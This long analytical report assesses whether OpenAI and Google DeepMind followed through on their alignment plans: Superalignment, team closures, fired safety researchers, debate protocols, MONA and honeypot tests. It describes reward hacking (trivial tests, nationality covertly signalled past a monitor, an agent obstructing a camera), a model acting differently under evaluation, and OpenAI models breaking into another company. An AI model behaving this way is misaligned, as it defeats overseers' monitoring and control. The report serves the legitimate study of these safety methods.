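In December 2023, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for outside research, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The suggested topics included weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight, so the programme could have extended much of the team's agenda.

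Academics have thanked the programme in their papers, so at least some of the money reached them. OpenAI's page doesn't list recipients or results, so it is hard to say much more about what the grants produced. At the advertised sizes, $10 million could have paid for anything from five large grants to a hundred small ones.

OpenAI continued to fund outside alignment research. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the company committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by a British government institute. The institute published the number of projects and the total awarded, which makes the money easier to track.

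### From alignment researcher to research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman gave new dates for automating research. He said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), an Engadget article reposted by Ammon News. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, was firmer. The Information reported him saying that OpenAI expected to have both by those dates. On X, Altman called them internal goals and warned that the company might "totally fail".

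Neither title contains the word "alignment". In 2023, the safety team planned to use the automated researcher to solve a safety problem. By 2025, Altman called the new goals the "core thrust of our research program". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took "legitimate AI researcher" to mean an AI that could handle whole research projects by itself.

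In September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is much more specific than the term "intern-level" used in the livestream. At a developer event later that month, Altman told the audience, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026).

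The published evidence mostly measures how much OpenAI uses AI agents. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of agents' work a day at the prices customers pay, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. An agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures measure how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

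Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests and found that the success rate, excluding unclear outcomes, generally rose between January and July. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with a definition of an intern that includes human direction, but it suggests an intern who needs a fair amount of supervision. High-level planning was still a very small part of the agents' output.

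Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. The objection is fair, although the definition is specific enough that an outside assessor with access from OpenAI could test whether the goal was met. The goal was also modest, and the usage figures make it believable that agents now do routine research work at OpenAI.

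These figures are less informative about alignment. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", which is reasonable because the two jobs need many of the same skills. But it sorts the agents' work by activity, such as writing code or analysing experiments, without separating alignment from work that makes models more capable. If agents speed up both equally, alignment research does not catch up with the systems it has to make safe. OpenAI warns that it can't assume alignment will keep pace, and says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

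OpenAI originally planned to build an automated researcher first and then use it to help solve alignment by July 2027. If that plan requires something like the researcher OpenAI now expects in March 2028, the system will arrive after the deadline. A less capable system might be enough, and the research intern could be a first version of it, but OpenAI has not argued this.

Leike took the same goal to Anthropic. Less than two weeks after he resigned, he wrote on X that his new team there would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. The agenda continued in recognisable form at a competitor, which is good for the field but doesn't mean OpenAI carried out its plan.

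### What OpenAI's later overviews kept

In 2025, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a broader document that also covers misuse and disruption to society. It keeps scalable oversight and cites AI-written critiques as a success. It also keeps the ideas of spending compute directly on alignment and using a model's intelligence to align it, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as an example. It does not mention an automated alignment researcher, weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability or deliberately misaligned models.

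OpenAI says it once saw AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now sees it as "one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". On this view, a company learns to make the next system safe by releasing and studying the current one, "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states".

OpenAI never applies this argument to Superalignment, though it could be a reason to give up a plan built around one future system. Its example of the old thinking is its cautious release of GPT-2. The 2023 plan was also closer to the new thinking than the contrast suggests, because it already proposed to study the problem on current models and to align stronger ones step by step.

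By November 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards operations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how staff keep a model in isolated environments during research, test its alignment and monitor it closely during internal use, and protect against misuse and misalignment once customers have it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

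Such measures protect against models that OpenAI doesn't fully trust, even if alignment remains unsolved. But they depend on people or monitoring systems noticing when something is wrong. The Superalignment plan was based on the prediction that people would eventually be unable to supervise AI reliably, a problem that faster shutdowns don't address.

In 2023, OpenAI asked how to get AI that is much smarter than people to follow human intent. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, company leaders Altman and Brockman still want to build smarter AI but argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such limits would make the 2023 question easier, or at least postpone its hardest version.

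### What publication records miss

Papers are poor evidence that an announcement caused the research. Work on critiques and automated interpretability began before the July 2023 announcement. The generalization project may have as well, since the announcement named the topic and referred to promising preliminary experiments, and Leike discussed generalization on AXRP the same month. A company takes little risk in promising research it has already begun, so completing that research counts as follow-through but is weaker evidence that the company will carry out a plan it has yet to start.

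The record also leaves out failed experiments, methods that went straight into products and studies that OpenAI considered too sensitive to publish. It can't show the papers that the team might have written with more compute. Published work can also be hard to check. The weak-to-strong team released code, but the ChatGPT preference data behind its worst result is proprietary.

OpenAI now publishes some alignment work on a research blog, introduced in *Hello World*, for rigorous contributions shorter than full papers from people across the company. A count of papers by a named alignment team would miss these posts. The blog also makes it harder to tell whether a given post continues the 2023 agenda.

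### The outcome codes

| Announced item | Code | Beside the code |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a scalable training method | Partly carried out | Research on oversight and generalization, but no method that works across tasks |
| Validate models with automated searches | Expanded | Now part of live monitoring, with outside assessors |
| Stress-test the whole process with misaligned models | Partly carried out | A published test of one detection technique |
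| Build an automated alignment researcher | Not yet due | Now a general AI researcher, with a target of March 2028 |
| Solve the core technical challenges by July 2027 | Dropped | Work on alignment continues without this date |
| Award $10 million in grants | Cannot be checked | Some grants reached researchers, but the total is not public |
| Have a research intern by September 2026 | Carried out | On the company's account, by its own definition |

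The code is "expanded" because OpenAI went beyond the searches it had described. This may look generous, since OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after its models had broken into another company, but the code depends on what the developer did, regardless of what prompted it.

The automated alignment researcher is harder to classify. OpenAI broadened the goal to AI research in general but has not explained why, as the label "replaced" would require. It still gives alignment as one of the new system's purposes, so the original goal is now part of a larger one.

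"Dropped" is the code most open to dispute, since the July 2027 deadline has not arrived and OpenAI never formally withdrew the target. But the company closed the team responsible for the target, left the date out of its 2025 overview, and scheduled the automated researcher for after the deadline.

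## Safety teams formed, merged and closed at OpenAI since 2024

In late 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams. One has since closed, one now reports to a research executive, and OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the third still exists. OpenAI rarely keeps a safety team in the same form for long, but these changes are fairly weak evidence that it stopped the teams' research.

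OpenAI replaced an older trust and safety division, whose head had stepped down, with the Superalignment, Safety Systems and Preparedness teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, and Preparedness assessed how dangerous each model was. OpenAI also had two smaller groups, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

| Date | Change |
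|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes |
| July 2024 | Preparedness loses its first head |
| September 2024 | Mission Alignment starts |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closes |
| April 2025 | Another head of Preparedness steps down |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment closes, and Preparedness gets a new head |
| July 2026 | All safety teams move under a research executive, and Preparedness loses its head again |
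| October 2026 | News breaks that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers |

### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, described his team's goal as "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern" increasingly capable AI, the newsletter Obsolete reported. The team's work was closer to policy than to technical research, and one sub-team studied economics. OpenAI does not appear to have announced when the team began, so it is unclear how long it lasted.

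Brundage told colleagues about the closure in his resignation message. He was leaving because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He had helped write OpenAI's rules on publication and thought some limits were reasonable, but for him they had "become too much". Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have explained why the team closed when he left. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial, so the team can't have closed because its work was done.

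The economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment. The remaining staff went to other teams, but he didn't say which, Fortune (2024) noted. Rosie Campbell, who later testified in Musk's lawsuit, had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on how to govern AI agents. When she left, she told colleagues she could see no place at OpenAI to continue that kind of work.

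### Mission Alignment

Altman announced on September 25, 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the new mission alignment team. Accounts of its purpose differ. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group that promoted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The newsletter Data Phoenix adds that the team was supposed to keep OpenAI's internal operations consistent with that mission. OpenAI itself described the team's purpose as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (quoted in Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

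The team lasted about 16 months and had seven members at the end. OpenAI confirmed that it had reassigned them, but doesn't seem to have said why the work no longer needed a team. Achiam became "chief futurist", a job that involved studying how the world would change, and left the company in July 2026.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* overstates the connection between two teams when it calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. Superalignment had about 25 people doing technical research, while Mission Alignment had seven people and a remit that was largely about communication and company culture. The work it inherited came from AGI Readiness, so some of Brundage's projects were due to change hands twice in less than a year and a half. The person who was supposed to take them over has since left OpenAI. Of all the work affected by these changes,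 these projects seem the most likely to have disappeared.

The Mission Alignment team counts as "dropped" under the outcome codes because OpenAI named no work to replace it. The AGI Readiness team gets no code because OpenAI had announced no plan to judge it against.

### Safety moves into research

In July 2026, Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganisation. The company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became Heidecke's interim replacement.

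Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever. In a statement to Wired, he said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

This is a more specific reason than OpenAI gave for the earlier closures, and it is plausible because a safety team that sees a model only shortly before launch can do little about how OpenAI trained it. But critics cited by The Next Web argue that a team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. OpenAI and its critics could both be right, since a team can gain influence over training while losing the ability to block a release. Glaese's background in alignment makes the arrangement less worrying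 than having safety staff report to a product executive.

The departures of safety leaders are weaker evidence about safety than they would otherwise be, because much of OpenAI's senior staff left the same summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke and Achiam among those who left, along with Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left that summer, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. One of Axios' sources described the wider departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

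### Is there still a Preparedness team?

Aleksander Mądry set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to test OpenAI's models before release for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Palazzolo reported in July 2024 that the company had moved him to another research role (*OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later led the team, stepped down in April 2025. On the day Obsolete reported this, OpenAI published a second version of the team's Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company tracks these risks. Dylan Scandinaro became head in February 2026, so the team had at least three leaders in under three years.

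In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the newspaper said that existing groups had taken over the team's work, with separate groups handling biological risks and cybersecurity. Brockman described the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

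An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report on August 18, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget apologised for its original story and stated that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

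In both accounts, the work continues and different senior people are responsible for different kinds of risk. Constantin also treats it as undisputed that these people sit within existing teams, but OpenAI's statement gives only the leaders' subjects and the person they report to. The accounts differ mainly on whether the researchers under those leaders still form one team, which an organisation chart would show.

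In the original article, Constantin objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This matters for dangers that span several subjects, such as a model that can both break into computers and speed up its own development. Jain could still form an overall view, because every leader reports to her, but she also has to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

The best evidence that the assessments continued is that OpenAI made its decision about Astra's cyber risk about a week after the reported closure. Somebody at the company was still applying the framework, and the company accepted the conclusion even though it led to the training pause. But the staff who reached it may have done most of the work before the end of July, so the decision is only an early indication of how the new arrangement performs. This report codes the assessments as "carried out" so far and the survival of the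 team itself as "cannot be checked".

### The October dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

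The three were doing work that matters for OpenAI's safety plans. Tomek Korbak had investigated why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face. Jasmine Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, and Mikita Balesni worked on evaluating alignment.

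In the letter, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had not been the source of a leak to the press. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not specify what they had done. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Any company needs rules about confidential material, and a safety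 researcher can break them with good intentions.

Other employees who believe that ordinary contact with an outside evaluator can cost them their jobs will be more careful, even if OpenAI had a good reason that it can't disclose. The letter warns that everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is".

When employees are afraid to speak out, their silence is less reassuring, but the complaints that do appear are not necessarily less credible. An example with invented numbers shows why. A reader thinks it equally likely that OpenAI has continued or abandoned some line of research. The chance that an insider complains publicly within a year is 80% if OpenAI has abandoned the work, and still 20% if it has continued, since people sometimes complain without good reason. After a year without complaints, the reader should put the probability of abandonment at 20%. If fear halves both chances,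 to 40% and 10%, the same silence leaves that probability at 40%. A complaint would raise it to 80% in either case.

There is reason to expect some insiders to keep talking. Korbak, Wang and Balesni criticised OpenAI under their own names within days, which would have been much riskier for employees bound by the exit agreements of early 2024. OpenAI has since let outside assessors work inside the company, but an employee may still notice something that nobody thought to include in the agreement that sets what those assessors can see.

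### From a closed team to stopped work

A named team is responsible for a line of research. When OpenAI closes the team and moves its members, each gets a new manager with other priorities, and no one is responsible for noticing that an old project has stalled. Campbell's experience after the AGI Readiness team closed fits this well.

A safety team's leader also argues for its share of compute. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". According to people close to the company, those who didn't work on language models often received too little or none. The Superalignment team also had trouble getting compute, and reportedly had more trouble after it lost Sutskever. Researchers scattered across other teams probably have even less bargaining power. However, most of OpenAI's alignment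 research uses language models, so complaints from image and video teams don't show that safety researchers' requests failed.

The opposite argument is that some safety work is better done close to training. The live monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 has to run while a model trains, and a separate team would need constant help from the people training it. If Chen's reorganisation gives safety researchers earlier access to models, they could accomplish more.

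OpenAI also kept hiring people for this work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni all joined or rejoined the company after it had closed Superalignment, and they worked on recognisable safety problems until it fired them. Tech Brew repeats an exchange from the New Yorker profile in which the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety and an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark may reflect how the company talks about such research, but the three researchers' work is good evidence against reading it to mean that nobody there was doing any.

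A team's closure is stronger evidence that its work has stopped for some kinds of research than for others. OpenAI needs risk assessments and monitoring to release models, so somebody will probably still do them after a team closes, though it is unclear whether those people can still say no to a release. OpenAI can release models without policy research or work on systems that don't exist yet. When it closes a team doing that kind of research without naming who will take over each project, at least some of the work has probably ended.

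Leaders often left before their teams closed. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both closed as their leaders resigned. Sometimes the departure may have caused the closure, because the team depended on its leader's standing or interests. A reader who already became more pessimistic when a leader left should not count the closure as wholly separate bad news.

### Changes at other developers

Google made a similar change in April 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved responsible-AI teams from the research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where the company builds its models. Chen gave nearly the same reason two years later. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products. The comparison is loose because both groups dealt more with present-day products than Superalignment did, but it suggests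 that moving safety staff closer to product and model development is common in the industry.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024. These moves don't show that Anthropic's teams are more stable than OpenAI's. OpenAI gave its safety teams names, leaders and public missions, and reporters follow the company unusually closely. A developer that never announces its teams can close one without anybody outside noticing, so counting closures would make a company look worse for having told the public more.

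### Evidence that would settle the question

The best-known count of OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the exit agreement. He told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Obsolete later described this as more than half of them leaving, although 14 out of 30 is slightly less than half. Kokotajlo had already left when he gave the estimate, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. OpenAI could provide a far more useful count by tracking how many staff work on each research question, rather than in each team, and using one definition before and after each reorganisation.

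Papers published after a team closes are easier to find than budgets, but they are slow to appear, and Brundage's complaint about publication limits suggests that some never do. Budgets would show a change sooner. It would be reasonable to say that OpenAI had largely given up work on a research question if the chip-hours and staff assigned to it both fell by more than half in the year after the team closed, and that the closure was mainly a change of management if both held steady.

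The most useful record for judging the 2026 merger would be a list of launches that safety staff asked to delay, both before and after July, with the outcome of each request. For AGI Readiness, OpenAI could more simply name who is now responsible for each project that Brundage handed over.

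## Google DeepMind's 2025 plan beside its own 2026 account

Google DeepMind's safety researchers say they kept the firmest promise in their April 2025 plan, to concentrate their oversight research on debate, but they have not yet published the experiments that take up most of that effort. Their July 2026 summary does not cover two other parts of the plan, robust training and uncertainty estimation. It does describe new work on current Gemini models, which the team used to avoid.

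### Planners as witnesses

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe nearly two years of research by the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI. Both also wrote parts of the 2025 plan, so at least two of the planners were still at Google DeepMind to report on it. By contrast, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team had left within a year of announcing their plan.

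Without these two insiders, the public might not know that the debate experiments exist. But they choose what to mention, and they have a reason to make the work look attractive because their summary points readers to the team's job openings. They organize the summary by research area and never go through the plan item by item, so a project that ended without an announcement would not appear.

The 2026 account is more trustworthy on what the team did than on how much influence it had, because colleagues could contradict a false claim about how researchers spend their time. The authors' "impression" that the team changed how the field thinks about models' written reasoning is much harder to check. In their favour, they admit some disappointments, including mostly negative results with sparse autoencoders.

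An August 2024 summary, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), provides a baseline because it listed the team's next steps. The team was rewriting its overall approach to safety, which became the 2025 plan. It hoped to finish some theoretical work on debate, and did. It wanted to settle which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires, and the company's next safety framework was much clearer about this. The summary also called for investment in adversarial training, uncertainty estimation and monitoring, of which only monitoring appears in the 2026 summary.

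### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Some answers are too long for a judge to follow even when a second AI criticises them. In recursive debate, one AI breaks its answer into smaller claims and its opponent picks one to challenge. The first AI then breaks that claim down, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The dispute might shrink to which version of a code library the company uses, which a judge can look up without understanding the rest.

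A dishonest debater can defeat this procedure by breaking an easy question into hard ones. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters learn from a fast test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but the opponent can't identify which without factoring the number, and there is no publicly known fast way to do that. The opponent can only guess, and must guess again each time the dishonest debater subdivides a range. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in real debate experiments.

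Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier job. One AI, the prover, still breaks up the claim, but the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each smaller claim is. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It earns a reward only if it gets the direction right, and the reward is larger when the estimator's error is larger. As the debate continues, the rules also penalise the estimator if its new probabilities don't fit its earlier ones.

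To see why this helps, suppose that exactly one of the ten assertions about factors is false. The estimator can give the whole argument no chance of being correct and still give each assertion a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false one either. Whichever assertion it picks is probably true, so the estimate for it is probably off by only ten percentage points, and the prover gains little from hiding the flaw.

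The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on the main claim. Suppose a proof has 100 steps that must all hold. A 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to fail. If the conclusion depends instead on what most of 100 tests show, and each test has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can be wrong at most 2% of the time.

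The protocol can therefore reject a correct argument for being too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a form a computer can check.

An opponent that guesses among ten claims in each of six rounds finds a single hidden flaw about once in a million debates. With the new protocol, the number of debates needed for training depends on how stable the argument is. For one as stable as the majority of tests, it would be about 2⁶, or 64, ignoring constants. The theory's upper limit on the estimator's computation is less encouraging. It includes a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 512 for three claims and over a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few pieces at a time.

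The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. According to a footnote in the July 23, 2026 version, three co-authors, all at universities, found and fixed the error. Shah and Farquhar present the protocol as progress and don't mention the correction. The omission is minor, since the idea survived. Researchers could find the mistake because the theorem was public, but nobody outside the company can check the experiments in the same way.

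The team had described those experiments quite specifically. In 2024, Shah and colleagues reported that debate did significantly worse than giving the judge all the information, and that they had only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges more accurate. They blamed the models' poor judging, so they planned to train the judges to act more like human judges, then train the debaters, and see whether the results improved. In the 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues added studies with people and suggested debates about complex code or factual accuracy, with human experts as judges.

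Two years after the first of these descriptions, Shah and Farquhar write that most of the oversight researchers' effort goes into experiments on debate, but that "this work has not been published yet". They don't explain why. The results could be poor, unfinished or commercially useful. The team has published discouraging results before, including on debate, so it is probably not just hiding a failure. But outsiders still don't know whether the first step, training the judges, helped.

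The team did publish *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of human raters who check facts with AI help. Evidence the AI gathered helped the raters a lot. When they also saw its reasoning and confidence, they sometimes trusted it too much and became less accurate. The 2025 plan had warned of this kind of over-reliance.

### MONA

Debate is supposed to help the overseer understand more. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes limiting what the model can learn, so that training doesn't encourage long plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

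The problem they address is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They concentrate on hacks that take several steps, at least two of which pay off only in combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such combinations because it trains the model to maximise

reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps.

With MONA, the model maximises

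reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer approves a step by predicting how useful it will be, without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer in advance, so it gains nothing from a step that secretly sets up a later trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a small Gemini model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its code scored well on those tests but badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. The MONA version scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, although the researchers gave both versions the same feedback on each step.

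In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

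The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent pushes a block into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned further ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that they could score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

The three settings are small and artificial. The researchers had to tell the coding model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. But the settings let them isolate the effect of short-sighted training, which worked in all three.

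The protection fails when approval depends on real outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a second, unchanging model made from the rewritten text, the model in training learned to signal nationality to the second one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, examines how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. This matters because measuring outcomes would often be cheaper for developers than having someone predict them.

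MONA also can't prevent a cheat that takes only one step, such as code that lists the expected answers. And it gives up good strategies that no person would have recognised, like Move 37, which baffled experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it. The researchers consider MONA "probably unnecessary" for current systems and advise developers to improve monitoring first.

The MONA paper appeared in January 2025, three months before the plan, so it can't count as follow-through. The plan called for more research on how much such limits reduce performance and whether developers could make them competitive. Shah and Farquhar describe the original paper but no later work of this kind. One possible reason, which the plan suggests, is that it is hard to collect evidence that MONA is working in a real system, because MONA helps most where people wouldn't notice the problem.

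### Tests for misalignment

In 2025, Shah and colleagues were tentative about tests to reveal whether a model is misaligned. One idea was a honeypot, a situation in which a misaligned model would behave differently from an aligned one. The model must not be able to tell the honeypot from real use. The team has since built honeypots from real deployment situations, as well as Gram, an automated auditor that looks for sabotage and tries to find its cause.

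Shah and Farquhar guess that honeypots would miss a very competent schemer, and they describe a typical project in this area as "either important or tractable, but not both". In one of their studies, Gemini behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it treated the test as a measure of strategic ability. A bad score can therefore result from the model misinterpreting what the test measures.

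The plan also covered safety cases. The simplest kind argues that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, though the plan warned that such arguments "may stop applying soon". The team developed tests of whether models understand their own situation and can act stealthily, and used them in a risk report on Gemini 3 Pro. But Shah and Farquhar never mention a safety case, so the team seems to have produced some of the evidence without the full argument. For more capable models, the plan relied on containment. The team has since published a roadmap for containing misaligned agents and helped build monitoring for agents that Google uses internally.

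### The missing items and the outcome codes

Robust training means training a model on a wider range of situations, including ones that researchers or other AIs designed to make it fail, in the hope that it will behave well in situations its developers never thought of. One of the plan's more unusual suggestions was to alter a model's internal activity directly, to imitate situations too difficult to construct in text.

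Uncertainty estimation would help the AI judges that supervise other models using little compute. Such a judge has to detect when it is likely to be wrong, so that it can pass a hard case to a slower, better judge. The plan warned that language models report their own uncertainty unreliably, and that a misaligned model might deliberately exploit the judge's blind spots.

The 2026 summary covers neither subject, but this is weak evidence that the company stopped the research, because the plan was Google DeepMind's and the summary covers only one team. In 2024, that team reported that other groups at Google had taken over its work on one form of uncertainty estimation, a method for detecting false answers from inconsistencies between a model's responses. The team has also advised more than 70 outside projects in two years, and some may cover the missing subjects.

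| Announced in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Published evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight: concentrate on debate | Most of the effort | The authors' word | Carried out |
| Oversight: address obfuscated arguments | A new protocol | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Carried out |
| Oversight: realistic debate experiments | Debate experiments, no details | None yet | Cannot be checked |
| Oversight: combine human and AI judgement | A fact-checking study | *Human-AI Complementarity* | Carried out |
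| Robust training | No mention | None named | Cannot be checked |
| Uncertainty estimation | No mention | None named | Cannot be checked |
| Safer design: more research on limited optimization | Only the original MONA paper | None since the plan | Cannot be checked |
| Safer design: counter biases towards misalignment from pretraining | Training on positive documents | A research post on Gemini 3 Flash | Partly carried out |
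| Alignment evaluations: honeypots | Honeypots and automated audits | *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* | Carried out |
| Safety cases: show inability | Capability tests, no full safety case | The Gemini 3 Pro report | Partly carried out |

Apart from the sentence on debate, the plan contains few statements of what the team will do. It describes most of these items only as necessary or promising research, so calling the gaps broken promises would be harsh. The new debate protocol is also weaker evidence of follow-through than it seems, because the team was already working on the problem in 2024 and published its solution only two months after the plan.

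### The growth of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it does if it finds them. In 2024, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team did much of this work itself. Shah and Farquhar say the work now involves "a huge number of teams across Google".

The framework's second version described the expected security and other safeguards in more detail and added a section on misalignment, which Dragan and colleagues believe was a first for any company. They credit two nonprofits, Apollo and Redwood Research, with advising on that section. The third version added harmful manipulation as a risk, and version 3.1 added a tier of less severe risks, for which the company has fewer internal obligations.

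This work is coded "expanded". In 2024, the team conceded that the framework contained no commitments, but argued that "what we care about is whether the work is actually done". By that standard, the best evidence is a change in what Google does with its models. Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with one such change, getting Google to start on safeguards early. This helped with probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, because putting them into a product means changing many parts of Google's systems. They don't name a release that the framework delayed or stopped.

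### Deep Alignment

For years, the team developed methods that it hoped would still work on superintelligence. It avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. Now, in a research area called Deep Alignment, the team looks for projects likely to carry over to future systems and works with the Gemini teams to get them into the product.

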